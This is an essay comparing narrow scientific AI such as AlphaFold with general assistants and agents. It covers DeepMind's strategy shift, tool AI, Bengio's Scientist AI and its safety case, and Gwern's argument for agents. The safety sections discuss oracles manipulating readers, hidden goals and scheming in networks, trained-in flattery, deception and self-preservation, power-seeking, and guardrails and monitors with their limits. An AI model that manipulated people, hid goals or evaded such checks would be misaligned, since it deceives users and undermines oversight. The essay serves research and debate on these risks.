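# Should AI labs focus on narrow scientific AI rather than general chatbots and agents?

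## Google DeepMind's strategy of solving single scientific problems, and how it changed

The best-known artificial intelligence (AI) companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, put much of their effort into general models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from broad data and can be used for many tasks. The companies sell these models as assistants, which answer users' requests, usually in conversation. Increasingly, they also sell agents, which pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with little human direction.

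Some researchers think AI companies should put more effort into narrow scientific AI, meaning systems built and trained for one scientific task. The standard example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Other critics object more to the independence of general AI systems than to their breadth. They defend tool AI, which gives information or results to a person who decides how to use them. Opponents reply that general agents will win commercially and do more for science.

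### Two separate distinctions

The two complaints concern different properties, though they are easy to confuse because AlphaFold is both narrow and a tool. A system is narrow or general depending on how many kinds of task it can do, and it is a tool or an agent depending on whether it only returns an answer or acts towards a goal. All four combinations have examples, though one of the examples is only a proposal.

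| | Only answers | Acts towards a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **One task** | AlphaFold | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program |
| **Many tasks** | Scientist AI (proposed) | An agent that runs on Gemini |

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a world champion at the board game Go, by four games to one in 2016. It chose its own moves in order to win, but it could only play Go. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants the reverse, a broadly capable system called Scientist AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Gemini agents are recent, and they combine broad ability with acting toward goals. In May 2026, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis was still describing agents as "starting to work" in Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we’re at the foothills of the singularity*.

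An argument against agents is therefore not enough to justify focusing on narrow systems, and someone who wants more systems like AlphaFold may not object to a narrow system that takes actions.

### How DeepMind picked its problems

In an interview with James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, explained how the laboratory selects scientific problems (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). He looks for three things. The problem should come down to a search through a space with too many combinations for a computer to try one by one. There should be enough data for a model to learn the layout of that space, or a simulator that can generate artificial data, and ideally both. There should also be a clear objective, some quantity to maximise or minimise, to guide the search.

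Hassabis also wants the solution to matter a great deal. He pictures all knowledge as a tree, and uses the term "root node problems" for those whose solutions open entire new branches of research. He counts protein folding as one, along with fusion energy, weather, materials design and fundamental mathematics.

Go passes the three tests almost perfectly. The game has about 10^170 possible positions, its rules are an exact simulator, and the objective is to win. AlphaGo began by studying human games. Its successor AlphaZero used none, as Hassabis explained in a 2026 interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, which Versolexis transcribed. The program started with random moves and played some 100,000 games against itself. DeepMind then trained a new version on the results, played it against the old one, and repeated the cycle. After sixteen or seventeen rounds, the program was better than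 the world champion.

Predicting protein structure is harder than playing Go, mainly because there is less data to learn from. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. The task is to predict that shape from the amino acid sequence alone. Hassabis estimates that an average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, so listing them all would take longer than the age of the universe. A program can produce unlimited correct examples of Go from the rules, but biologists had no equivalent for proteins. They had about 150,000 structures, worked out over thirty to forty years with very expensive equipment, which Hassabis calls "just about enough data". AlphaFold learned from these structures which shapes tend to go with which patterns of amino acids, so it had to consider only a tiny fraction of the possible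 shapes for a new sequence.

Hassabis's example of an objective in nature is free energy, which a physical system tends to minimise. More practically, anyone could score a predicted shape against the one measured in the laboratory.

These tests rule out more problems than the phrase "more things like AlphaFold" suggests. A field with neither an archive like the biologists' nor a good simulator fails them, however important its problem. Someone must also have already posed the problem in a way that allows answers to be scored numerically. Systems like AlphaFold do not attempt to find the right question to ask. In the same conversation, Hassabis calls this the hardest part of science and says that AI systems cannot yet do it.

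### What AlphaFold solved and what it left open

DeepMind began work on AlphaFold in 2018. Two years later the second version dominated the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a blind test that compares predicted protein structures with unreleased experimental ones. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that John Moult, the computational biologist who co-founded CASP, said at the time that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the structure-prediction problem. This is about as good as evidence on a narrow system gets, because people outside DeepMind ran the test and the answers were secret.

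Speed mattered nearly as much as accuracy. Groups in the field had usually set up a server where other scientists submitted a sequence and got a structure back, perhaps days later. Hassabis told Abram that in a 2021 meeting he worked out on his phone that a server was unnecessary. At ten seconds a protein, one machine would take about 63 years to process the 200 million proteins then known to science, so a modest number of machines could finish within a year. (Randolph gives a slower figure of minutes or hours for each model.) DeepMind predicted structures for all 200 million proteins and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, put the results in a free database.

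Hassabis says more than three million scientists now use AlphaFold. In his favourite result, research teams combined its predictions with experimental data to work out the shape of the nuclear pore complex, a very large ring that opens and closes to let nutrients in and out of the cell nucleus. Other groups have used AlphaFold's database in work towards a malaria vaccine and hardier crops. Hassabis thinks AlphaFold most helps people who study neglected diseases or obscure organisms and could never have paid for the laboratory work. He and John Jumper, who together led the creation of AlphaFold 2, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

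Moult's phrase "largely solved" referred to the benchmark. Many proteins work as parts of larger molecular machinery and switch between several shapes as they work. Researchers still struggle to predict these shapes or how other molecules will bind to the proteins, and Moult told Randolph that a "whole string of these problems" remains. Hassabis describes similar limits. AlphaFold 2 predicted the static structure of a single protein. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how molecules interact in pairs, including proteins with DNA, RNA and potential drugs. But a living cell depends on cascades that involve many molecules at once, and Hassabis expects to need much better systems before he can simulate even a yeast cell.

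Knowing a protein's structure is only one small part of drug discovery, according to Hassabis. Chemists must also find which part of the protein's surface to target and design a compound that binds there. They must then check that the compound doesn't bind to the body's other proteins, of which there are some 20,000, because unwanted binding causes side effects. The claim that protein folding was a root node has held up well for basic biology, where Moult agrees that AlphaFold "opened up large areas of science". For treatments, the claim was still mostly a forecast when Hassabis told Abram that some drugs AlphaFold had helped develop were in clinical trials.

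### What Hassabis would have preferred

People who want AI companies to concentrate on science often cite a regret that Hassabis expressed to the *Guardian* in 2025. He said that if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer". In the 2026 interview, Abram read this back to him and asked what the change of course had gained and lost.

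He said he would have liked the world's best scientists to collaborate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. They would have worked together in an effort like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and made sure they understood each step before taking the next. This might have taken a decade or two longer, but in the meantime laboratories would have built many narrow systems like AlphaFold, and people would have had new medicines, materials and energy sources.

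AGI is the goal of this plan, and Hassabis has never proposed giving it up. He told Manyika that he has "no doubt" that today's general models will form the backbone of any future AGI, though he would not be surprised if a few more breakthroughs were also needed. Even the narrow systems were to use algorithms from the AGI programme, much as AlphaFold followed from AlphaGo. He regrets the order and pace of AI development, which lends some support to those who want more narrow science now, but very little to anyone who wants companies to stop building general models.

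The plan also depended on a guess that turned out wrong. Hassabis and his colleagues expected machines to need one to three more breakthroughs before they could handle language and abstract concepts. The transformer, a neural-network design from Google's own researchers, was enough once developers added some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If language had stayed hard, narrow systems would have been the most useful AI available for years, and the companies would have lost little by waiting.

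He sees real advantages in the way AI has developed. Progress is faster, the public can use systems perhaps three to six months behind those in the laboratories, and society can adjust in steps instead of meeting AGI all at once. He also argues that developers cannot fully understand a system until millions of people have tried it, but his own ideal of a careful scientific collaboration behind closed doors would have gone without that test. He does not explain how anyone would have held rival companies or states to the slower timetable. In June 2026, at an event hosted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he spoke of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and asked for regulation quick enough to keep up with them.

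Hassabis returned to these themes in a talk with the investor Reid Hoffman for the podcast *Masters of Scale*. According to a Chinese-language summary from mid-November, 新浪网's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), he named science, medicine and human health as the purpose of AI research. He worried that AI systems that improve themselves without human review could develop faster than people can control. He also wanted developers to prioritise intelligent tools for now and to keep the ability to correct and stop them. On this account, he was contrasting tools with conscious beings, so he was not necessarily endorsing tool AI. He also called for isolating agents and monitoring their behaviour, which assumes that companies will keep building them.

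### From grand challenges to Gemini

According to Abram, Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google because Google promised to let it concentrate on scientific research, and for a long time it did. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red" (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). In 2023 the company merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit and Jeff Dean its chief scientist (21CTO, *Google Merges DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind*). Hassabis was now responsible for Google's consumer AI as well as its science.

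In late July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had broken up its AlphaFold team. According to The Decoder's summary, *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, most of the original AlphaFold authors had moved to other work inside the company over the previous year, and nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left it. Those who stayed went to projects built around Gemini, to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, or to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Google's parent, Alphabet, spun out of DeepMind in 2021.

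Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, told the *Financial Times* that for nine years the laboratory had organised its science around grand challenges, with one concrete goal for each project. "The strategy has evolved," he said. DeepMind now also builds systems on top of Gemini that assist scientists and should eventually automate parts of their work. The Decoder concludes that DeepMind is abandoning the old approach, which is a stronger claim than Kohli made. 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), which summarises the same report, also emphasises the Gemini systems, but it adds DeepMind's statement that the staff moves reflect its changing scientific priorities. Some of AlphaFold's researchers moved directly to fusion and enzyme design, which are scientific problems with goals of their own.

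Early in 2026, Jumper and another AlphaFold researcher, Jonas Adler, joined "Code Strike", a Google team that was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI programming. In June Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, and Adler and a third AlphaFold colleague, Alexander Pritzel, followed. DeepMind employees who talked to Nolan attributed the wave of departures that summer to aggressive recruitment, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich on shares in companies about to go public, so the three researchers' moves may not have been a judgment on narrow AI. Anthropic had also launched a product for biology and drug discovery that year, so Jumper was not necessarily turning away from science.

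AlphaFold's public database and prediction server are still available, although the title *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026) suggests otherwise. A small team at the European Bioinformatics Institute adds newly sequenced proteins every year. A DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph that many of the staff moves had happened more than a year before the news came out, so the decision was largely an earlier one. By July 2026, when the breakup was reported, researchers elsewhere had reproduced and extended much of the work. Moult found the breakup "not surprising". He thinks DeepMind picked protein structure because success or failure would be easy to see, and looked for its next mission once it had succeeded.

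A week after the report, on 5 August, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. He and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change drew the laboratory further into Google and shifted power from London to California. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

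Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. Hassabis supports this in his own note, where he wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". Kohli's account of how DeepMind now organises its research is better evidence of a change in strategy than the new job titles. Hassabis wrote that he would advise on AGI, which he feels is "close at hand", and speed up the search for new medicines at Isomorphic Labs, which he continues to lead.

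## The safety case for AI that answers but does not act

Hassabis objected to the order and pace of AI development. The case for tool AI is older and rests on a different fear, that the most serious risks of advanced AI come from systems that pursue goals in the world.

### Karnofsky's tools and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of superhuman AI. One reason was that the institute seemed to have neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one. The user can then follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

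Karnofsky said that agents and tools both begin by calculating, from a fixed body of data, which action would do best by some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences. He thought programmers could separate these two steps in almost any software, and so could build even an AGI that reports instead of acting. Such a program would have no goal that it could advance by deceiving its user. Some people expected that someone would build an agent anyway in a race for power. Karnofsky replied that a programmer that reckless would also ignore theories of safe agents, so the remedy was security.

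Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, answered that "just make suggestions" is simple to say in English but not to specify in a program. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* argues that a program that explains plans to people must choose among a great many possible explanations, and somebody has to specify how it chooses. He borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. Scoring the program on accuracy does not rule this out, because the patient's belief makes the prediction come true, and scoring it on good outcomes would permit useful lies.

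Yudkowsky also pointed out that people would have to trust many answers they could not check. His example was a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a cancer-curing protein, where nobody could confirm even that the protein folds as the program predicts. That example is less convincing now, because biologists can measure a protein's shape, which is how CASP tested AlphaFold. The worry is weakest for problems like the one DeepMind chose, where a laboratory can check the answer, and much stronger for advice about a company's strategy or a country's laws.

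Karnofsky's argument relied on programmers being able to find and replace the step where a program carries out its choice. The weakness of this assumption was harder to see in 2012. A large neural network has no line of code for that step. Its developers can still deny it access to other software, but they cannot tell from its weights how it selects what to display.

Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, philosophers then at Oxford, had been working on a similar idea, a very capable AI confined to answering questions, which they called an oracle. Karnofsky thought they were picturing an agent locked in a box. Bostrom and Armstrong worried that confinement would fail because people read the answers and act on them, so an oracle with any goals of its own could manipulate its readers. Even a harmless-looking goal could cause trouble. For example, an oracle that maximised its long-run accuracy would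 benefit from making the world more predictable. Armstrong later studied one remedy, asking for the answer that would be correct if nobody read it. This removes the reward for manipulation, but the forecast then describes a slightly different world from the one in which people use it.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether general ability had to come in a single system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from how people already develop AI. They pick a task, gather data, define an objective, then train and test a system. As software takes over these steps, AI can improve AI ever faster without any one system rewriting itself. The products are services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. Drexler called the collection Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Since it includes the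 service of developing new services, it could in principle cover everything a general agent can do. Customers could still order a long-lived agent with broad goals, but nobody would need one to get the benefits of general ability.

Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, both AI safety researchers, found much of this plausible as a first stage but doubted that it would last. A system that learns many tasks together can use what it learns from one task on another, which separately built services cannot easily do. Some valuable jobs, such as running a company, also have no natural end point and do not divide easily into bounded tasks. Other critics added that a large enough network of services might behave like an agent even if no single service did.

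Large language models have mostly supported the point about learning tasks together, since developers trained broad models first and derived specialised products from them. Drexler answered in *The Open Agency Model* (2023) and other posts that one broad model can still fill many bounded roles. Some copies propose plans, others criticise them, people choose, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan. This preserves the safety idea but gives up most of what CAIS offered advocates of narrow AI, because the boundaries now depend on how a company deploys its model, and the company can remove them whenever an open-ended agent would sell better.

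### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, builds the restriction into training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to two standard training methods. Developers train language models to imitate human text, which can pass on human goals such as self-preservation. They then reward the models for answers that people approve of, which can favour flattery or deception. Scientist AI would use neither method in its final form, although a short-term version would adapt an existing language model.

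The design has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that would explain the data. It weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. Every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability. An inference machine then takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over all the theories that remain plausible. It keeps no memory of earlier queries.

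The training data also need unusual preparation. A sentence such as "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" goes in as a record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim on a certain date. Whether the claim is true is a separate, unobserved variable, which the system must estimate from the rest of the data. Users can then ask about the world, whereas an ordinary language model might answer only with what somebody would say about it.

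Bengio and colleagues break agency down into three pillars:

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- Affordances are the actions open to a system.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program has it, because it favours winning over losing.

Proponents of Scientist AI argue that people could lose control of a system only if it has intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world), so removing any one of these should be enough. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to reporting probabilities, and is meant to have no goals. The design deliberately cuts two of the three because each is a matter of degree, and one might be only partly removed.

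Narrow AI limits intelligence instead, and Bengio's group accepts in the same paper that narrow agents might be safe enough to operate. The paper also says that most research stays within one domain, so specialised networks may be enough for now. For harder problems, a general Scientist AI could generate the training data for narrow successors. It could also help researchers test competing theories by finding the experiment expected to reduce the uncertainty between them the most, which people would then carry out. Bengio's group is therefore more open to narrow scientific AI than its general design suggests, but treats it as one safe option among several.

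### A guardrail at work

Scientist AI's other main use would be as a guardrail on agents that companies build anyway. Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's computers proposes to install a security patch on the server that controls the drug pumps. The hospital blocks any action with more than a 1% chance (an invented figure) of making a patient miss a dose.

The guardrail has two theories. Under the first, which has a probability of 90%, the patch is compatible with the pumps and the chance of a missed dose is 0.1%. Under the second, with a probability of 10%, the patch is incompatible and the chance is 20%. The estimated risk is

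0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%,

so the guardrail blocks the action. A system that relied only on its best theory would have reported 0.1% and let the patch through. Now suppose that staff try the patch on a spare pump and it works. If an incompatible patch would pass this test one time in ten, the probability of incompatibility falls to about 1.1% and the risk to about 0.3%. The guardrail allows the patch.

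The 2025 design also accounts for ambiguity in the rule's wording. If a dose that arrives an hour late might reasonably count as missed, the guardrail has to cover that reading too. A later version compares the odds of harm with and without the action. Suppose leaving the server unpatched carries a 0.5% risk of a missed dose because attackers could break in. The untested patch then multiplies the odds of harm by about four, while the tested one lowers them. This rule works better in cases like the hospital's, where doing nothing is also risky.

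Bengio and colleagues themselves say that a guardrail of this kind must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Otherwise the agent could find actions whose harm the guardrail fails to predict.

### The safety case of July 2026

In July 2026, LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal to build Scientist AI, released a formal version of the argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers only the Predictor, the component that estimates probabilities, and examines how likely training is to produce a dangerous one. The designers name a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server, and set a limit on how much the system may raise the odds of that event compared with a system that never answers. A Predictor counts as dangerous if it exceeds this limit even with a guardrail in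 place.

The argument needs several assumptions:

- Every training record is either a verified fact or a claim with a named source, and nobody has chosen the data to steer the outcome.
- The training objective has a single best solution, which is the set of probabilities that follows from the data and the starting assumptions. A guardrail that used those ideal probabilities would keep the total risk within the limit.
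- Training never rewards or selects a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The paper calls this consequence invariance.
- The harm takes many coordinated errors, so dangerous Predictors are rare among untrained ones, even when the comparison covers only Predictors with about the same training loss (the measure of how far they are from the ideal).
- Training does not greatly increase the share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss.

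The result is a short inequality:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the most that training can multiply the share at any level. After training, the share at each level is therefore at most C times R. The overall chance of a dangerous Predictor is an average over the levels, so it is also at most C times R. If R were one in a million and C were a thousand, that chance would be at most one in a thousand. If C were instead a million, the bound would be 1, which is no guarantee.

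The safety case therefore depends almost entirely on the last assumption holding with a small enough C. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is only algebra once that assumption is granted. They expect C to be small because consequence invariance gives training no signal towards the dangerous Predictors. This is a good reason to expect less trouble than with reinforcement learning, but it does not quantify C, because training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, through some other property that lowers the loss.

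Errors in one neural network often have a common cause, which also weakens the case for a small R. The paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that must misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users before a mass harm occurs. If each error had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10^-20,000. The paper calls this figure illustrative, and its theorem does not assume independence. But a Predictor that never learned to recognise slow manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason.

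Nobody can yet compute C or R directly. The paper proposes training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones at similar levels of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The method for preparing the data is also unfinished, and so far the paper only lists its requirements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That is the design's aim, and the mathematics makes it plausible under the assumptions, but the paper does not test it on a trained system.

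### Loops and hidden goals

One technical objection is that a predictor becomes an agent once somebody puts it in a loop. A user asks what an agent would do to reach some goal, has a simple program carry out the answer, reports the result and asks again. Bengio and colleagues described this route themselves in 2025. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of possible routes to superintelligence, goes further and describes even a question-answering model that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text, though one with less control over events.

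LawZero puts the loop into a "scaffold", ordinary code outside the Predictor that people can read and audit. The scaffold holds the goal and proposes actions, and the Predictor estimates their harm. The scaffold also has to handle predictions that make themselves true. For example, publishing a forecast that a bank will fail could cause a run on the bank, while publishing a forecast that it will survive could calm its customers, so either forecast could prove correct. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a paper on such cases, notes that LawZero's design leaves the choice between these forecasts to the scaffold. People must therefore specify in advance how the scaffold should choose.

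This improves on a goal hidden in a network's weights, but a loop can still pursue a badly chosen goal competently. The 2025 paper concedes that asking for plans of action could bring back the risk of power-seeking, because acquiring resources helps with almost any plan. The 2026 theorem does not cover agents built on the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper about assurance for whole AI systems, accordingly treats Scientist AI as one layer that needs independent verification and operational controls around it.

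Bengio has moved some way towards his critics. Scientist AI began as an alternative to agents and has become, at least in part, a way of building safer ones. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he had put too much emphasis on safe oracles when "the world is demanding and building" agents, and that the Predictor would first be used to improve the monitors around them. LawZero says its research now includes agentic extensions.

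The other objection is that training may produce hidden goals even though nobody rewards them. A network might contain a process that answers honestly almost everywhere but falsely where that serves its goal. Bengio's group replied in 2025 that a theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to write down, and ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less probable at the start. Scheming would also use computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions. Both points apply most directly to an ideally trained system. Real networks only approximate that ideal, so the case for them also depends on the 2026 paper's argument about rarity.

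A network may also hold information that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, accepts that his system might withhold knowledge but argues that it would not lie, so people could trust it when it was confident. The 2026 paper concedes that a hidden process could in principle give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety, and again relies on such processes being rare. A forum essay, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, predicts that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agents. Researchers have observed deception in current models, but this cannot settle the question because those models learned by the methods that LawZero wants to avoid.

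### Related proposals

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, physicists who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, want society to build tool AI instead of AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, a scheme similar to Bengio's pillars. He would keep powerful systems that lack at least one of the three. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024. Its original plan was for an AI "gatekeeper" to check proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and pass only those with a proof that the risk stayed below a set limit. Such a proof is a stricter requirement than Scientist AI's estimated probabilities, and someone would have to write an adequate model of each domain. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company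 Hugging Face make a case that depends much less on superintelligence. Their *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) ranks systems by how much control people hand over and finds that the risks to safety, privacy and security grow with each step. They would accept agents that people can restrict and override, but not ones that write and run their own code without limits.

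## The case for general assistants and agents

All of these proposals put a person, or a check that people control, between an AI system and the world. One objection is that a company that removes the check will get more done. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, develops this objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that agents will be worth more than tools because they don't wait for people, and that agents will also become more intelligent. The second claim weakens the case for tool AI more than the first, because Karnofsky assumed that a tool and an agent did the same calculation.

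### Waiting for people

The first half of Gwern's argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As one part of a process gets faster, speeding it up further helps less, because the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, the firm can at most double its speed by improving its algorithm.

Suppose an agent's job has 1,000 steps that take two seconds each, and a person needs three minutes to review a step. Suppose also that two of the steps would be serious mistakes, and that the reviewer catches every mistake in the steps she reviews.

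| Steps reviewed | Total time | Mistakes caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 33 minutes | 0 |
| One in 100, at random | about an hour | 0.02 |
| All | about 50 hours | 2 |

With full review, even an infinitely fast AI would save only 33 minutes out of 50 hours. Gwern describes this pressure to give up review, which grows as AI gets faster. But a company can recover nearly all of the speed while keeping some review, if it knows which steps to check. Random checks are almost useless here. Stopping the agent only before irreversible actions might catch both mistakes with the same half-hour of a person's time.

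The times don't show how much harm a mistake does. Full review takes 25 hours of work for each mistake it prevents, which is too much if the mistake only means rerunning some software, but well worth it if the mistake would wipe a hospital's records. The example also assumes that the reviewer is always free and never gets bored, and it depends heavily on each step taking two seconds. If each step were a laboratory experiment that took two days, a three-minute review would add about 0.1% to the total. The argument from speed is therefore strong for programming and trading, but much weaker for the experimental science that Hassabis wanted AI to do first.

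Gwern expects human reviewers to become a source of errors as well as delay. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked from moves the program suggested, and from around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Chess is a favourable case for this argument, since both sides agree on what winning is. A person reviewing an agent's plan for a company, however, may be checking whether the goal is right, and that check would still be needed if the agent became better at reaching the goal.

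Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but thinks the commercial pressure to build them will always be there. Some of the companies' harshest critics agree about the pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the labs are making AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

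### Choosing what to learn from

The second half of Gwern's argument is that a program can learn from fewer tests if it chooses them itself. For example, a program might be looking for the concentration, somewhere between 0 and 100 units, above which a compound kills a cell culture. To find it to within one unit, the program needs about 100 tests if they are evenly spaced and fixed in advance. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it can start at 50, halve the range each time, and finish in seven. Real problems can rarely be halved this neatly, but Gwern cites statistical work in which adaptive experiments beat simple designs by 50% or more.

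The same idea applies at many levels. A network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. During training, an algorithm can choose which examples to study next or try out new network designs. AlphaGo reached professional strength by imitating human moves but became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained. Gwern also offers a proof that agents can't be worse than tools: an agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever a tool does. The proof depends on the agent having enough data to learn when acting is pointless. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can take far more computing power to train.

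Most of these choices are a long way from pursuing goals in the world, though. AlphaFold uses attention, a mechanism for concentrating on parts of the input, yet everyone calls it a tool. Scientist AI would pick the most informative experiment and leave people to carry it out, which captures much of the gain in the cell-culture example. Large language models also fit the argument poorly, because they learned most of their broad knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text. Reinforcement learning then made them much better at mathematics and programming, so Gwern was partly right. A tool clearly misses the learning that comes from thousands of quick attempts without human involvement, as in robotics or long software projects.

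Neither half of the argument is a reason to prefer general systems to narrow ones. AlphaZero had all the advantages of an agent but could play only board games.

### A researcher's whole job

The case for general AI comes mainly from AI companies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "virtual biologist" that does everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and designing experiments. It would run those experiments by directing laboratory robots or people. He thinks it is a mistake to see AI in biology as only a tool for analysing data. He expects many copies of this virtual biologist to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years.

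Amdahl's law also applies to research. If finding a protein's structure takes up a tenth of a drug project's time, a perfect AlphaFold saves only that tenth, and every other step needs its own narrow system. A general agent could work on all the steps, including choosing the question, which no narrow system attempts.

The law also limits Amodei's biologist. If experiments and clinical trials took half of a project's time, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would only double the speed. Amodei acknowledges that faster thinking does not make cells grow or trials run faster. His forecast depends on the AI finding ways around these delays, such as better measurements or drugs so effective that smaller trials suffice. That is possible, but it depends on biology as much as on the AI.

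OpenAI has similar plans. In 2025 it set up OpenAI for Science, a team that adapts its general models for working scientists. That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said the company might not meet it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published about a week later, said that most people still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries by 2026 and more significant ones by 2028, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI was "already accelerating scientific discovery".

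The companies also want everyone to be able to use this technology. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compared AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s and ran lights, water pumps, refrigerators and radios. The comparison suits an assistant better than it suits AlphaFold, because people can use an assistant, like electricity, in ways its providers didn't foresee. It is less useful for deciding whether AI should act on its own.

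Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's work on superintelligence, thinks companies can have superhuman ability without a system that does everything. Microsoft started a "humanist superintelligence" team under him in November 2025, Outlook Business reported in *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*. Suleyman wants AI that works on particular problems within set limits, and he expects it to be mostly specific to one domain, such as medicine or clean energy. His best example was a diagnostic system that solved about 85% of difficult published cases, while doctors working without colleagues or reference books solved about 20%.

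The system assigned roles to general models from other companies, and it performed best with one of OpenAI's. Suleyman's proposal therefore restricts what companies deploy more than what they build. It answers Amodei's argument for problems that fall entirely within one domain, but someone still has to train the underlying general model.

### Who pays for the science

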